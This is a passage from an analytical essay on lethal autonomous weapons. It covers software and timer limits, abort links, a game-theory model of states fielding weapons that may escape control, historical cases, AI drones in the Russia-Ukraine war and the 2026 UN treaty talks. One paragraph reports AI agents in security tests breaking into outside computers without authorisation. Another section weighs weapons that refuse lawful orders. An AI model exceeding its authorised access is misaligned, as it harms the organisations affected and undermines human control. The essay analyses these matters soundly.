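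Technology and Society therefore proposes certifying that a weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances. That is a fairer standard than perfection, but it isn't easy to prove that a weapon meets it. If pilots attack the wrong target once in 10,000 missions, testers need about 30,000 trials without such a mistake to show that a machine does better, and the trials must resemble the missions that pilots fly.

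### Limits on area and time

Containing a weapon depends less on predicting what it will meet. Richard and colleagues think that, if test methods mature, testers can still support some narrow claims about AI agents, such as that a system stays within a bounded mission and obeys constraints that other software enforces while it runs. French policy also relies on limits of this kind. Article 36 suggests that a weapon that attacks a broad class of objects should be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time than one that attacks a narrow class.

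A limit set in software can contain a failure only if that software still works. In the ceasefire example, software keeps the drones inside a box of 100 square kilometres. If the drones fly at 100 km/h and have two hours of fuel, one that ignores the box can reach anything within 200 km, an area of about 126,000 square kilometres. False satellite-navigation signals could have a similar effect by making the software place the drone inside the box when it had left. Carrying less fuel would reduce the possible harm whatever the software did, but it would also give the drones less time to find tanks.

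A separate timer that disarms the warhead offers stronger protection. If the main software breaks its limits once in 1,000 missions, the timer fails once in 1,000, and the two failures are independent, both will happen together once in a million missions. Testers can check each part with about 3,000 trials without a failure, but testing the whole drone to the one-in-a-million standard would take about three million.

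However, the saving depends on failures being independent, and Butler and Finelli warn that this may not hold even for programs written by different teams. A simple electronic timer with its own battery is a better choice than a second program on the same computer.

States have already agreed to a rule for mines that allows some failures but limits how long the danger lasts. The CCW's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, requires remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to destroy or deactivate themselves. They must be designed so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

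Self-deactivation makes a drone somewhat less useful to the army. An enemy who knows the time limit can hide until it passes, and the army has to keep launching replacements. A timer that trips too early wastes the drone, perhaps just as it reaches a target.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in their security tests had broken into outside organisations' computers without authorisation. Richard and colleagues see such incidents as a symptom of testing that is still largely ad hoc. A capable weapon may likewise find a way past a software limit that its testers believed was secure. The incidents do not show how often this would happen, and a drone that can only recognise tanks and steer towards them has far fewer ways to get past a limit than an agent that writes and runs its own code.

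### The price of an abort link

A link lets a commander respond to events that the preset limits do not cover, such as a ceasefire. But it helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Some weapons send pictures until impact, so the pilot can turn them away at the last moment. Technology and Society points out that people need about half a second to react even when paying full attention, and that stress and time pressure make their decisions worse. The officer in the F/A-18 case could have aborted the missile but did not, even though the Army board believed the evidence was there.

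A permanent link also exposes drones to the jamming and tracking that autonomy is meant to avoid. Each operator can watch only a few drones closely, so an army that launches 1,000 needs either hundreds of operators or much looser supervision.

Engineers can reduce the danger from jamming by giving the weapon a permission that expires. The drones may attack for, say, ten minutes, and must stop unless a new signal extends the permission. If the link fails, an attack the commander wants to call off can continue for at most ten minutes. But an enemy who can jam the link for ten minutes can end any attack. With a one-hour permission, the drones can keep attacking through shorter periods of jamming, but an unwanted attack can also last up to an hour. The commander has to balance these two risks when setting the time limit, and the right limit differs between a tense border and an open war.

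### A machine that refuses

Guaranteeing obedience raises a moral problem, because a perfectly obedient weapon also carries out unlawful orders. Engineers could build a weapon that refuses them, but it would sometimes refuse lawful orders as well. Suppose that commanders give 100,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful. A weapon that refuses 90 percent of the unlawful orders and 1 percent of the lawful ones would refuse 90 unlawful orders and 999 lawful ones. Commanders would see about 11 mistaken refusals for every correct one, and many would want to switch the feature off.

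The errors would be hard to reduce because the lawfulness of an attack often depends on facts the weapon does not have. A bridge full of civilian cars may be a lawful target if an enemy column is about to cross it, but may not be if the column has turned back. An enemy who learned the rules for refusal could also exploit them, for example by painting red crosses on ammunition lorries.

A weapon that may refuse to attack can still always obey an order to stop. Its commander can then halt any attack but cannot be sure that the weapon will carry one out. If a drone hunting tanks mistakenly refuses to attack, it usually just misses an opportunity. The same mistake by a system defending a ship against missiles could lead to the loss of the ship, so a navy would accept far fewer mistaken refusals from that system.

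Refusal can also fit within the chain of command. If the general staff forbids attacks on hospitals and engineers build that rule into the weapon, a weapon that refuses a captain's order to shell a hospital is obeying the captain's superiors. This protects civilians from a rogue officer, but not from a government that wants the hospital destroyed, because the government can order its engineers to remove the rule.

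## Would states field a weapon that might escape control?

Engineers can reduce the risk that a weapon escapes control but cannot remove it, so a state considering such a weapon has to weigh the remaining risk against the advantage it expects. It also has to guess what its rivals will do. The following model uses invented numbers and only illustrates how two states' choices interact.

### Two states and one risky weapon

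Two states each decide whether to field the weapon. The weapon escapes control at some point in its service with probability p, and its owner then loses L = 90. A state that fields it alone gains G = 10 if it works. A state without the weapon loses D = 40 if the other state fields it. If both states field it, the gain cancels out and each has an expected loss of pL. If neither does, each gets 0.

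When the rival has no such weapon, the expected payoff from fielding one is 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p, which is above 0 only if p is below 0.10. When the rival has fielded one, a state loses 40 if it does not field the weapon and an expected 90p if it does, so it should field the weapon too if p is below 40/90, or about 0.44. In general, the lower threshold is G/(G + L) and the upper one is D/L.

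This table gives one state's expected result at three values of p:

| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this state fields the weapon | +5 | −10 | −40 |
| Neither state fields it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both states field it | −4.5 | −18 | −45 |
| Only the rival fields it | −40 | −40 | −40 |

When p is below 0.10, each state fields the weapon whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. At p = 0.05, for example, each loses 4.5 instead of nothing. Rivals in this position would both like a ban but would arm without one.

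When p is between 0.10 and about 0.44, neither state would field the weapon first, but each would field it if the other did. At p = 0.20, a state that fields the weapon alone loses 10. If its rival already has the weapon, the state loses 18 by fielding it too and 40 by not doing so. The situation is therefore stable if both states have the weapon or if neither does.

Which of these they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Suppose a state thinks its rival will field the weapon with probability q. With p = 0.20, the state loses 10(1 − q) + 18q on average if it fields the weapon and 40q if it goes without. The two are equal when q is 10/32, so a state that thinks its rival is more than about 31 percent likely to field the weapon should field it too. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could reason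 themselves into a similar position, as each came to fear what the other feared. A government that sees its rival growing nervous has a reason to raise its own estimate of q, even if neither wanted the weapon at first.

When p is above 0.44, neither state would field the weapon, even if its rival did. At p = 0.50, a state whose rival has the weapon would lose 45 by fielding it too and 40 by going without.

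The French claim that armies have no use for the weapon is fully true only above 0.44 and is false below 0.10. Between those thresholds, France is right that no state gains by arming first, but Pakistan is also right that states will respond if others arm.

Because p covers the weapon's whole service, it can reach these thresholds even at the much lower failure rates that testers discuss. If a weapon escapes control once in 10,000 missions, p passes 0.10 after about 1,050 missions and 0.44 after about 5,900. A large air campaign could reach either number within weeks. Most failures, however, would do the owner much less harm than a disaster on the scale of L.

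The result also depends on the generous assumption that a state's own weapon protects it even after escaping control. If a state whose weapon escapes also suffers the loss of 40, the expected loss from following the rival is 130p, and the upper threshold falls to about 0.31. A second generous assumption is that only the same weapon can offset the rival's. If jammers or interceptors cut D from 40 to 20, the upper threshold falls to 0.22, so research on defences can make restraint easier.

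The model also gives both states the true value of p. Real governments have to estimate it, and an army that believes p is 0.05 will field a weapon even if the true figure is 0.50. A better-informed rival would not field one in response, but it would still be exposed to the first army's weapon.

### When other people bear the harm

A state mainly counts the harm it suffers itself. If half of the 90 falls on outsiders, such as enemy civilians or a neutral neighbour, the owner's L drops to 45, which raises the lower threshold to about 0.18 and the upper one to about 0.89. At p = 0.15, a state that would not have fielded the weapon first now fields it whatever its rival does, even though the weapon is as dangerous as before.

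Harming outsiders does have consequences for the state that owns the weapon. Allies may stop sending arms, a neighbour may retaliate, and voters may object. But these consequences are uncertain and often arrive late, while a drone that attacks its own battalion causes an immediate loss. The control objection is therefore strongest for weapons used close to the state's own troops and weakest for those sent deep into enemy territory.

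### Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance"

So far, escape has been only a drawback, but Schelling described a kind of threat whose whole purpose is to risk losing control. He was addressing the problem that a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the war would destroy both countries. His chapter on such threats, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), is titled "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance".

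In a later book, he illustrated this with two climbers who are roped together beside a crevasse and disagree about what to do next, as History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the rope would drag both down, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. Another History News Network article describes a similar contest on a cliff, in which a player wins by dancing nearer to the edge than the other can bear. The player only has to seem willing to accept more risk of an accident.

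In another invented example, two states dispute a border post worth 12 to one and 8 to the other, and each would lose 100 in a war. Nobody believes a threat of certain war, because the state making it would lose 100 to win 12. A 10 percent risk of war means an average loss of 10 for each state. The state that values the post at 12 can accept that risk, but its rival does better to withdraw than to accept an average loss of 10 to keep something worth 8.

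A weapon that might fire without orders could help a government deter a rival. The government could place such weapons along the border and truthfully tell the rival that it cannot be certain they will not fire. Perfectly obedient weapons would not deter the rival, since it would expect the government never to give the order. This contradicts the control objection's first premise, that a useful weapon has to obey.

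Schelling's argument still requires the owner to keep some control. The threat works only if the rival knows about the risk and believes that backing down will end it. If the weapons could still start a war after the rival withdrew, the rival would gain nothing by withdrawing. The owner therefore needs to be able to switch the weapons off or remove them, even if it leaves the firing partly to chance. It also has to keep the risk small, because an accident would ruin both states.

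### Gas at Loos, 1915

When Britain first used poison gas, it seems to have behaved very much like a state between the two thresholds. The government had rejected early proposals to use gas because doing so would violate the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, according to the encyclopedia article *Battle of Loos*. Germany then released gas at Ypres on 22 April 1915. Britain condemned the attack, according to the National Army Museum, but decided on 3 May to use gas itself.

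Patrick writes in *Scotland's regiments suffered heavily in the great advance* that General Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the British attack at Loos that September, wanted gas to make up for what he considered insufficient artillery. Engineers had shown him a wave of chlorine in August. His army knew that the weapon depended on the weather, and Haig waited for a favourable forecast before deciding to use it. The plan called for 5,100 cylinders holding 140 tons of chlorine, an amount meant to overwhelm German masks.

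Early on 25 September 1915, at the Battle of Loos, advisers told Haig that the weather was changeable and that he should release the gas as soon as possible. He gave the order at 5.15. Troops at the front reported that the air was too calm, but Haig told them to go ahead, and they opened the cylinders at 5.50, according to History Learning's *The Battle of Loos*. In places the gas blew back into the British trenches. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* puts the British gas casualties at 2,632, of whom seven died. History Learning attributes all of these casualties to one officer near the La Bassée Canal who released his gas too late, so accounts differ on how far the wind alone was responsible.

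Once the British released the chlorine, they could not call it back or steer it around friendly trenches. Until then, commanders were still in control. Haig chose the day and the hour, and reports from the front gave him a chance to cancel.

Haig had already planned another gas attack in the following days if the weather allowed, according to the History Learning Site, and British forces kept using gas until the war ended in 1918. After gas harmed its own soldiers, the army responded by improving its control over the weapon. It came to rely more on shells and projectors, which carried the gas to the enemy's lines before releasing it.

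In the model's terms, an escape at Loos was likely but did relatively little harm, causing seven deaths in a battle where Britain suffered some 50,000 casualties. Chlorine also cannot choose targets or depart from orders, so Loos is evidence only about whether an army will accept a weapon that may harm its own side. British reluctance to use gas first also does not explain why Germany did.

### Torpedoes that turned back

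A submarine crew in the Second World War had no way to recall a torpedo. An American torpedo was supposed to turn to the bearing the crew had set and then run straight, but sometimes it kept turning and came back. Amusing Planet (2019) counts at least 30 documented circular runs by torpedoes from American submarines. Two of them, both in 1944, sank the submarines that had fired them, USS Tullibee and USS Tang, the latter being the most successful American submarine of the war.

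These torpedoes had no homing system. The crew chose the target, the course and the moment to fire, and lost control only of the course, when the steering failed. The United States lost 52 submarines in World War II, two of them to their own torpedoes, but its navy kept using torpedoes, much as the US Army kept the Patriot after the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003.

Germany's wartime T5 torpedo is closer to an autonomous weapon. It homed on noise, especially from a ship's propellers. The chapter *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* explains that the crew fired it on a collision course, as they would an ordinary torpedo, and that it turned towards a noise once it was close enough to detect one. Its course did not need to be exact, so each target was in effect larger than for an ordinary torpedo.

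A submarine also has noisy propellers, so the T5 could home in on the boat that fired it. To prevent this, the Germans made it run straight for its first 400 metres before it began homing on sound. Crews still had standing orders to dive to 60 metres and stop the engines, according to WW2DB. A boat lying still at that depth could not watch its target through the periscope or chase another ship. The German navy accepted this inconvenience in return for a weapon that hit more often.

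WW2DB mentions considerable speculation that a T5 acoustic torpedo sank U-972, the submarine that had launched it. Nobody has found the wreck, and Allied warships may have sunk the submarine instead, so the case is weak evidence of how often T5s hit the submarines that fired them. There is much better evidence that Germany kept using acoustic torpedoes. Its submarines first fired them in September 1943 and used them for the last 20 months of the war.

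The captain chose whether to fire the T5 torpedo and in which direction, but could not redirect or stop it after launch. Its homing system determined which noise it followed. Pakistan's definition would probably cover the T5, because the torpedo could pick one ship out of a convoy by itself. It would not be fully autonomous under the French definition of 2021, because it could not give itself another task.

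These torpedoes show that a navy may accept a weapon that might kill its own crew. They still fit the French position, because the failures they risked were narrow and familiar. Captains knew roughly how a T5 could go wrong and what to do about it, and its batteries limited its range.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union feared that an American nuclear strike might kill its leaders before they could order a response. Perimeter, sometimes called Dead Hand, was part of its solution. Its command missiles could send a launch order to individual missile silos, bypassing the intermediate levels of command (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

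The leadership first had to issue a preliminary command, which authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if nuclear explosions had occurred and both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post had been lost. Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who describes a system that lay semi-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of an attack.

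People disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. The think tank RAND describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or live commands from the national leadership. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that a handful of duty officers in deep bunkers might have made the decision to launch. The two accounts are compatible if the officers were there to act when the national leaders could not. Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve post would have had.

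Soviet planners discussed a mode in which the reserve post would issue the order automatically, perhaps with no human involved. One idea in the 1980s was to switch it on during a period of threat and tell the adversary. Documents that Podvig cites show that the idea did not have enough support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

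Perimeter therefore removed the national leadership's control at the moment of launch but kept human authority lower down the chain of command. It is some of the best evidence for the French claim, because a government considered handing the decision to a machine and declined despite a strong military reason to do it. The stakes were also far higher than with a drone, and even a tiny p is too much if L is the destruction of the country. According to an interview that Podvig cites, the designers of the Soviet nuclear command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

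As with Schelling's threat, telling the adversary about the automatic mode was meant to discourage an attack. But its main threat was certain retaliation, and the chance of a false launch was an unwanted side effect. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter itself secret. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who had worked on nuclear command, later called this secrecy "utter stupidity", because a system like Perimeter could deter only an adversary who knew about it.

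Secrecy made more sense if the system was partly for the Soviet leaders' own benefit. On this view, the leaders gained control before an attack by accepting less of it afterwards, because a leader who was sure that someone could still retaliate had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes one of Thompson's sources as saying that the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads".

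The danger of a false launch was obvious in advance, and RAND still treats the possibility that Perimeter falsely indicates an attack as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war. No such launch has happened. Podvig warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Thompson said in 2009 that Perimeter was still in place at a lower level of alert.

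### American reluctance and the fear of rivals

The physicist Mark Gubrud, who campaigns for a ban, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that the American military also resisted some autonomous weapons for many years. It worried about whether they were lawful, whether anyone could control them, and whether they would hit friendly forces. The last two worries are examples of the control objection.

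Gubrud gives two examples, CAPTOR, a mine that launched a homing torpedo at passing submarines, and LOCAAS, a small cruise missile meant to circle over a battlefield and search for tanks or people. The military phased out CAPTOR and cancelled LOCAAS. Gubrud does not show that worries about control ended either programme, and money or changing needs may have mattered more. CAPTOR had also been in service, so it is weaker evidence that states would refuse such weapons than a weapon that was never fielded.

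He then describes how rivalry weakened this reluctance. In 2013 the Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Rogozin called for weapons that "strike on their own" and pointed to American work. Robert Work, the American deputy defence secretary, worried that adversaries might field fully autonomous weapons and said the United States might then need to "delegate authority to machines", because people cannot act as fast as machines.

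Each official used the other country's plans to justify his own country's, which is how states between the thresholds would behave. The French Defense Ethics Committee also expected enemies to seek fully autonomous weapons, but it recommended research on defences. Officials who want funding have reason to exaggerate foreign programmes, so these speeches do not prove that either country would have stayed out if the other had.

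### Autonomous targeting in the Russia-Ukraine war

Shekhovtsov writes in *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing* that by 2026 drones were causing 70 to 80 percent of casualties on both sides of the Russia-Ukraine war. He attributes the rapid development of new drones mainly to jamming. Both armies have fielded drones that can finish an attack without a link to an operator.

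The most common version is target lock. An operator picks a target and marks it for the drone's camera, and the software keeps the drone on course even if its link to the operator fails. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He calls target lock very useful, partly because steep dives can break some drones' satellite links even without jamming. He also says all the systems then on the battlefield kept a human substantially involved.

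One attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka shows the advantage. A Russian drone crew was thought to be inside, and jamming brought down the first two drones that Ukrainian pilots sent, both ordinary models. A third pilot locked a Bumblebee onto the warehouse and handed control to the drone. It lost its link near the ground but still hit the outer wall. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* reports that Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, according to the manufacturer's documents.

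With target lock, commanders can no longer call off the last part of the attack, but a person has already chosen the target. This is little different from firing a guided missile, so it does not count against the French position.

Ukrainian analysts who examined captured Russian V2U drones found an Nvidia computer running software that could select and attack targets after launch. McAuliffe reports in *Lethal algorithms* that variants from late 2025 had no external communications hardware, so no operator could have redirected or recalled them. She says drones with some autonomy are still a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used, though reliable numbers do not exist.

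On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators had directed it to a particular petrol station. Near the end of its flight, software chose what to hit. Specialists who examined the wreckage said the software was trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded beside it, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

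The drone seems to have been heading for the kind of object it was built to find, so the immediate failure was in its steering. A human pilot might have flown around the building or abandoned the attack, but human pilots also crash. The deaths are stronger evidence that Russia was willing to use an experimental system in a city than that the software picked the wrong target.

Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. Some of it has outside support. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of the recovered parts showed its Jetson Orin, a civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Researchers also reported finding unencrypted data listing the kinds of objects the system had learned to attack.

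*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the drone fully autonomous, as many news reports did, while McAuliffe writes of "partial autonomy". McAuliffe's description fits better under the French definition of 2021, because people chose the petrol station and the type of object, and nobody has reported that the drone could give itself a different mission. A V2U without communications hardware comes closer to the French definition of 2016, because it has no link to its commanders, but someone still set its task before launch. So Russia appears to have given up the power to recall a weapon and to approve its exact target, but not the power to set its mission.

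Ukraine has experimented with similar weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that a Ukrainian drone had selected its own targets in Crimea without contact with a pilot, though Ukraine was not mass-producing it. McAuliffe also mentions reports of autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut but doubts whether they chose their own targets, because other reports described them as pre-programmed.

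Some Ukrainian specialists still make the control objection. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one said that if a drone had to fly 200 kilometres by itself, an error could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians. He expected drones to need operators even in the medium term, at least to guide them to the right area before they start searching. That would keep any harm within a known area, much as the French rules do.

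The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian weapons, argues the opposite about cost, saying that these weapons are cheap and numerous enough for armies to do without mandatory human control, and that attacking in large numbers would completely cancel out even a 25 percent error rate. If four drones attack and each independently has a 25 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one gets it right is 1 − 0.25⁴, or about 99.6 percent. This arithmetic is persuasive for an army that cares only about destroying the target.

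But if an army sends 1,000 such drones, about 250 will still go wrong, and the harm to its own side depends on where they are. Ukrainian civilians bear nearly all the harm from a Russian drone's mistakes over a Ukrainian city, so Russia's L is low there. The same drone would be much less attractive to Russia near the front, where it might attack Russian infantry. Ukraine has more to lose from errors over occupied territory, because many of the civilians there are its own citizens. This difference could help explain why Russia seems more willing to use drones that nobody can recall, although Russia's larger resources and Ukraine's dependence on Western support could explain it too.

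Jamming gives each army a reason to field these drones even if its enemy has none, as states do below the lower threshold. Rivalry adds to the pressure. When he was deputy prime minister, Fedorov said that Ukraine had to deploy AI drones quickly and widely or fall behind. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will remove humans from targeting decisions completely.

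Outsiders may not be able to tell when that happens. Both armies also use software that gathers battlefield data and offers commanders a choice of attacks, and both say a person still decides. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that it is impossible to find out how true this is (interview reprinted in Dominican Republic Post, *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, 2026). She added that commanders under pressure often do what the AI suggests.

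The deaths in Zaporizhzhia do not seem to have slowed Russia. On 12 August Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. McAuliffe wrote in September that Russia was also adding similar technology to its Geran attack drones, which it already launches in large numbers.

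## What a ban would add if no army wants such weapons

If armies have no use for fully autonomous weapons, states give up nothing by joining a treaty against them, but the treaty may also change nothing, because nobody was going to build them. A ban would serve a purpose if some government does want the weapons, but then they seem to have a use after all, and the French argument of 2016 fails. Anyone who believes both that the weapons are useless and that states should ban them has to explain what a ban would achieve.

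One reason a ban could help is that governments make mistakes. An army that underestimates how often a weapon will escape control may want it and field it, even though it will do the army more harm than good.

A ban on useless weapons may also do harm if it reaches further than intended. In September 2026, India warned that new rules should not stigmatise emerging technologies or impede legitimate research. Turkey insisted that nothing in the Geneva talks should oblige states to share source code or training data. Neither government was defending weapons that nobody can control, and their worries depend on what a treaty covers.

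### Narrow definitions

Campaigners for a treaty complain that France defines the prohibited class so narrowly that it excludes nearly every weapon under development. The war in Ukraine is good evidence for this. Nobody has reported a weapon there that gives itself a new mission, so the French ban would probably not cover even Russia's V2U or the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

China drew the line more narrowly still. In a position paper for the GGE in April 2018, it gave LAWS five basic characteristics:

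- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control during the whole task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions, situations and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expect.

China used the same list in 2022 to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It accepted highly autonomous weapons that remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

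If a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the Chinese definition, that definition does not cover version B of the ceasefire drones, because version B attacks only armoured vehicles and nobody has said that it learns. The French definition does cover it. A Chinese-style ban would add very little to existing law, because IHL already forbids attacks that make no distinction between targets. In 2018 China also supported only a ban on using such weapons, not on developing them.

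A ban can be worth having even if it covers no weapon in service, as with blinding lasers. Engineers might soon build a weapon that rewrites its own mission. The campaigners' complaint is more serious if a government offers a ban on future weapons instead of rules for existing ones.

France replies that the second tier of a treaty would regulate the remaining weapons. This reply was weak in 2021, when France wanted to leave the second-tier rules to each government's own policies. It has been stronger since 2024, when France supported a binding protocol with both tiers. How fully it answers the complaint now depends on what the second tier would require.

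### The ceasefire drones under the two drafts

The draft that France wrote with six other European states and the Pakistani draft of 2023 both have two tiers, but they treat the ceasefire drones differently:

| | French draft | Pakistani draft |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, link working | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits, if a human can interrupt the attack and no civilians are in the box |
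| Version A, link jammed | Still allowed, because the drones keep to their last orders | Not allowed, because nobody can interrupt the attack |
| Version B | Prohibited, because the drones can extend their own limits | Not allowed, because the drones change their area and time without human approval |

The two governments agree about version B, which nobody is known to have built, but not about version A under jamming, which closely resembles drones that armies already use.

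Pakistan's draft does not define human control, so it is unclear how serious a breach version A would be. The jammed drones at least break the rule on interruption. If control requires a human decision about each tank, version A is prohibited even when the link works perfectly.

The drafts also lead to different results if a bus route crosses the box. Pakistan's draft would allow such weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, so the commander could not launch version A there. Under the French draft, the commander could launch it after judging, as IHL requires for any attack, that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive and that all feasible precautions were in place.

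If engineers changed version B so that its drones needed a human's approval to leave the box, both drafts would allow the change. But drones with a jammed link could not receive approval and would have to stay inside. They would then behave like version A, and the two governments would disagree about them again.

### The experts' report of September 2026

The GGE met for 30 days over three years. From its second session in 2024 it worked on a single text in which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had combined governments' proposals, and it negotiated neither draft as such. The talks finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records, because the chair had stopped the clock. The following week he told delegates that they had adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September, according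 to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

The report describes LAWS in roughly the way Pakistan does, by what they can do. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair put on record that the description depends on a system's capabilities, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. Delegates had asked about an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". He explained that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system counts as LAWS.

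On this reading, both versions of the ceasefire drones are LAWS, because the commander ordered them to attack any enemy armoured vehicle they found. If the commander had identified one column of tanks and sent the drones against it, they might not have counted as LAWS. A Ukrainian drone with target lock presumably doesn't count either, since the pilot has already chosen the target.

A broad description prohibits nothing by itself, and the report's prohibitions are much weaker than either France or Pakistan wanted. Human Rights Watch welcomed the restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, but regretted that the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It blamed changes demanded by states including Russia and the United States. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad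 support throughout the talks but had been dropped.

The missing rule that matters most for France concerns changes of mission. Norway said the final text did not include a requirement for humans to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets. France also listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission among the subjects still to discuss. The rule may have disappeared very late, since Turkey was still explaining, hours before the adoption, how it understood a paragraph that apparently dealt with mission parameters.

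The report therefore contained neither Pakistan's ban on weapons with unpredictable effects nor the rule that separates France's prohibited class from the rest. A government could probably field version B without contradicting the report, if it judged that the drones could comply with IHL and that its commanders had exercised enough control before launch. France nevertheless told the preparatory meeting that the report confirmed the two-tier approach. Cuba disagreed and listed the two tiers among the things the text did not reflect.

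### The chain of command in the text

France's case against fully autonomous weapons rests on the chain of command, which earlier drafts of the GGE text mentioned. In the group's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), one measure states "should" take was to operate LAWS "under a responsible chain of command and control", and a human would also have to assess the legal obligations. During the last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph that included oversight by a responsible chain of command. On 3 September, Armenia welcomed the fact that the chair's revised draft still contained the idea, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

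The wording on the chain of command probably remained in the text after the final night. Delegations that complained about deletions at the preparatory meeting did not list it as one, though none quoted it as part of the final text either.

The report does not make it a legal duty, because the text is non-binding. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* points this out. An army could also satisfy such a provision fairly easily. Responsible officers might check that an attack was lawful, launch version A, and lose contact with it ten minutes later. Turkey said on record that control and human judgement do not require constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use, and Italy said that humans may exercise both indirectly.

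### How France and Pakistan spoke and voted

France and Pakistan both supported Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), along with 37 other CCW parties and three observer states. The 42 states said they were ready to "move ahead towards negotiations", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

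France was more cautious a year later. On 3 September 2026 it reminded the GGE that the text was not a treaty and said it could accept the chair's draft as it stood. At the preparatory meeting the following week, it said that the group's next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Austria, Brazil and Ireland rejected another round of discussion without negotiations. Pakistan did not speak in that debate, but neither did most CCW parties, so its silence is poor evidence of a change of policy.

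In October, the First Committee of the General Assembly voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), 163 states voted for it and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. France and Pakistan were not among the five, and only 25 of the UN's 193 members neither supported nor opposed the resolution. Both therefore probably voted in favour, as their statement of 2025 would suggest, though the totals alone do not prove it.

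The CCW Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, decided by consensus, so neither country had a vote to cast. Neither had joined the seven states that proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty beforehand. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. France had instead written a paper with Belgium, Germany and Singapore that set out several options for the next step, including continuing the existing talks.

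### The mandate of 21 November

About 100 states at the Review Conference wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, and the final bargaining lasted until after four in the morning on 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate".

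The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A News reported that a binding protocol is one possibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to begin negotiating one immediately. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

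The conference's Swiss president expects the work to clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. France, China and Pakistan disagree on this question, so they may spend the two years on much the same argument about definitions.

### Reassuring states that would follow

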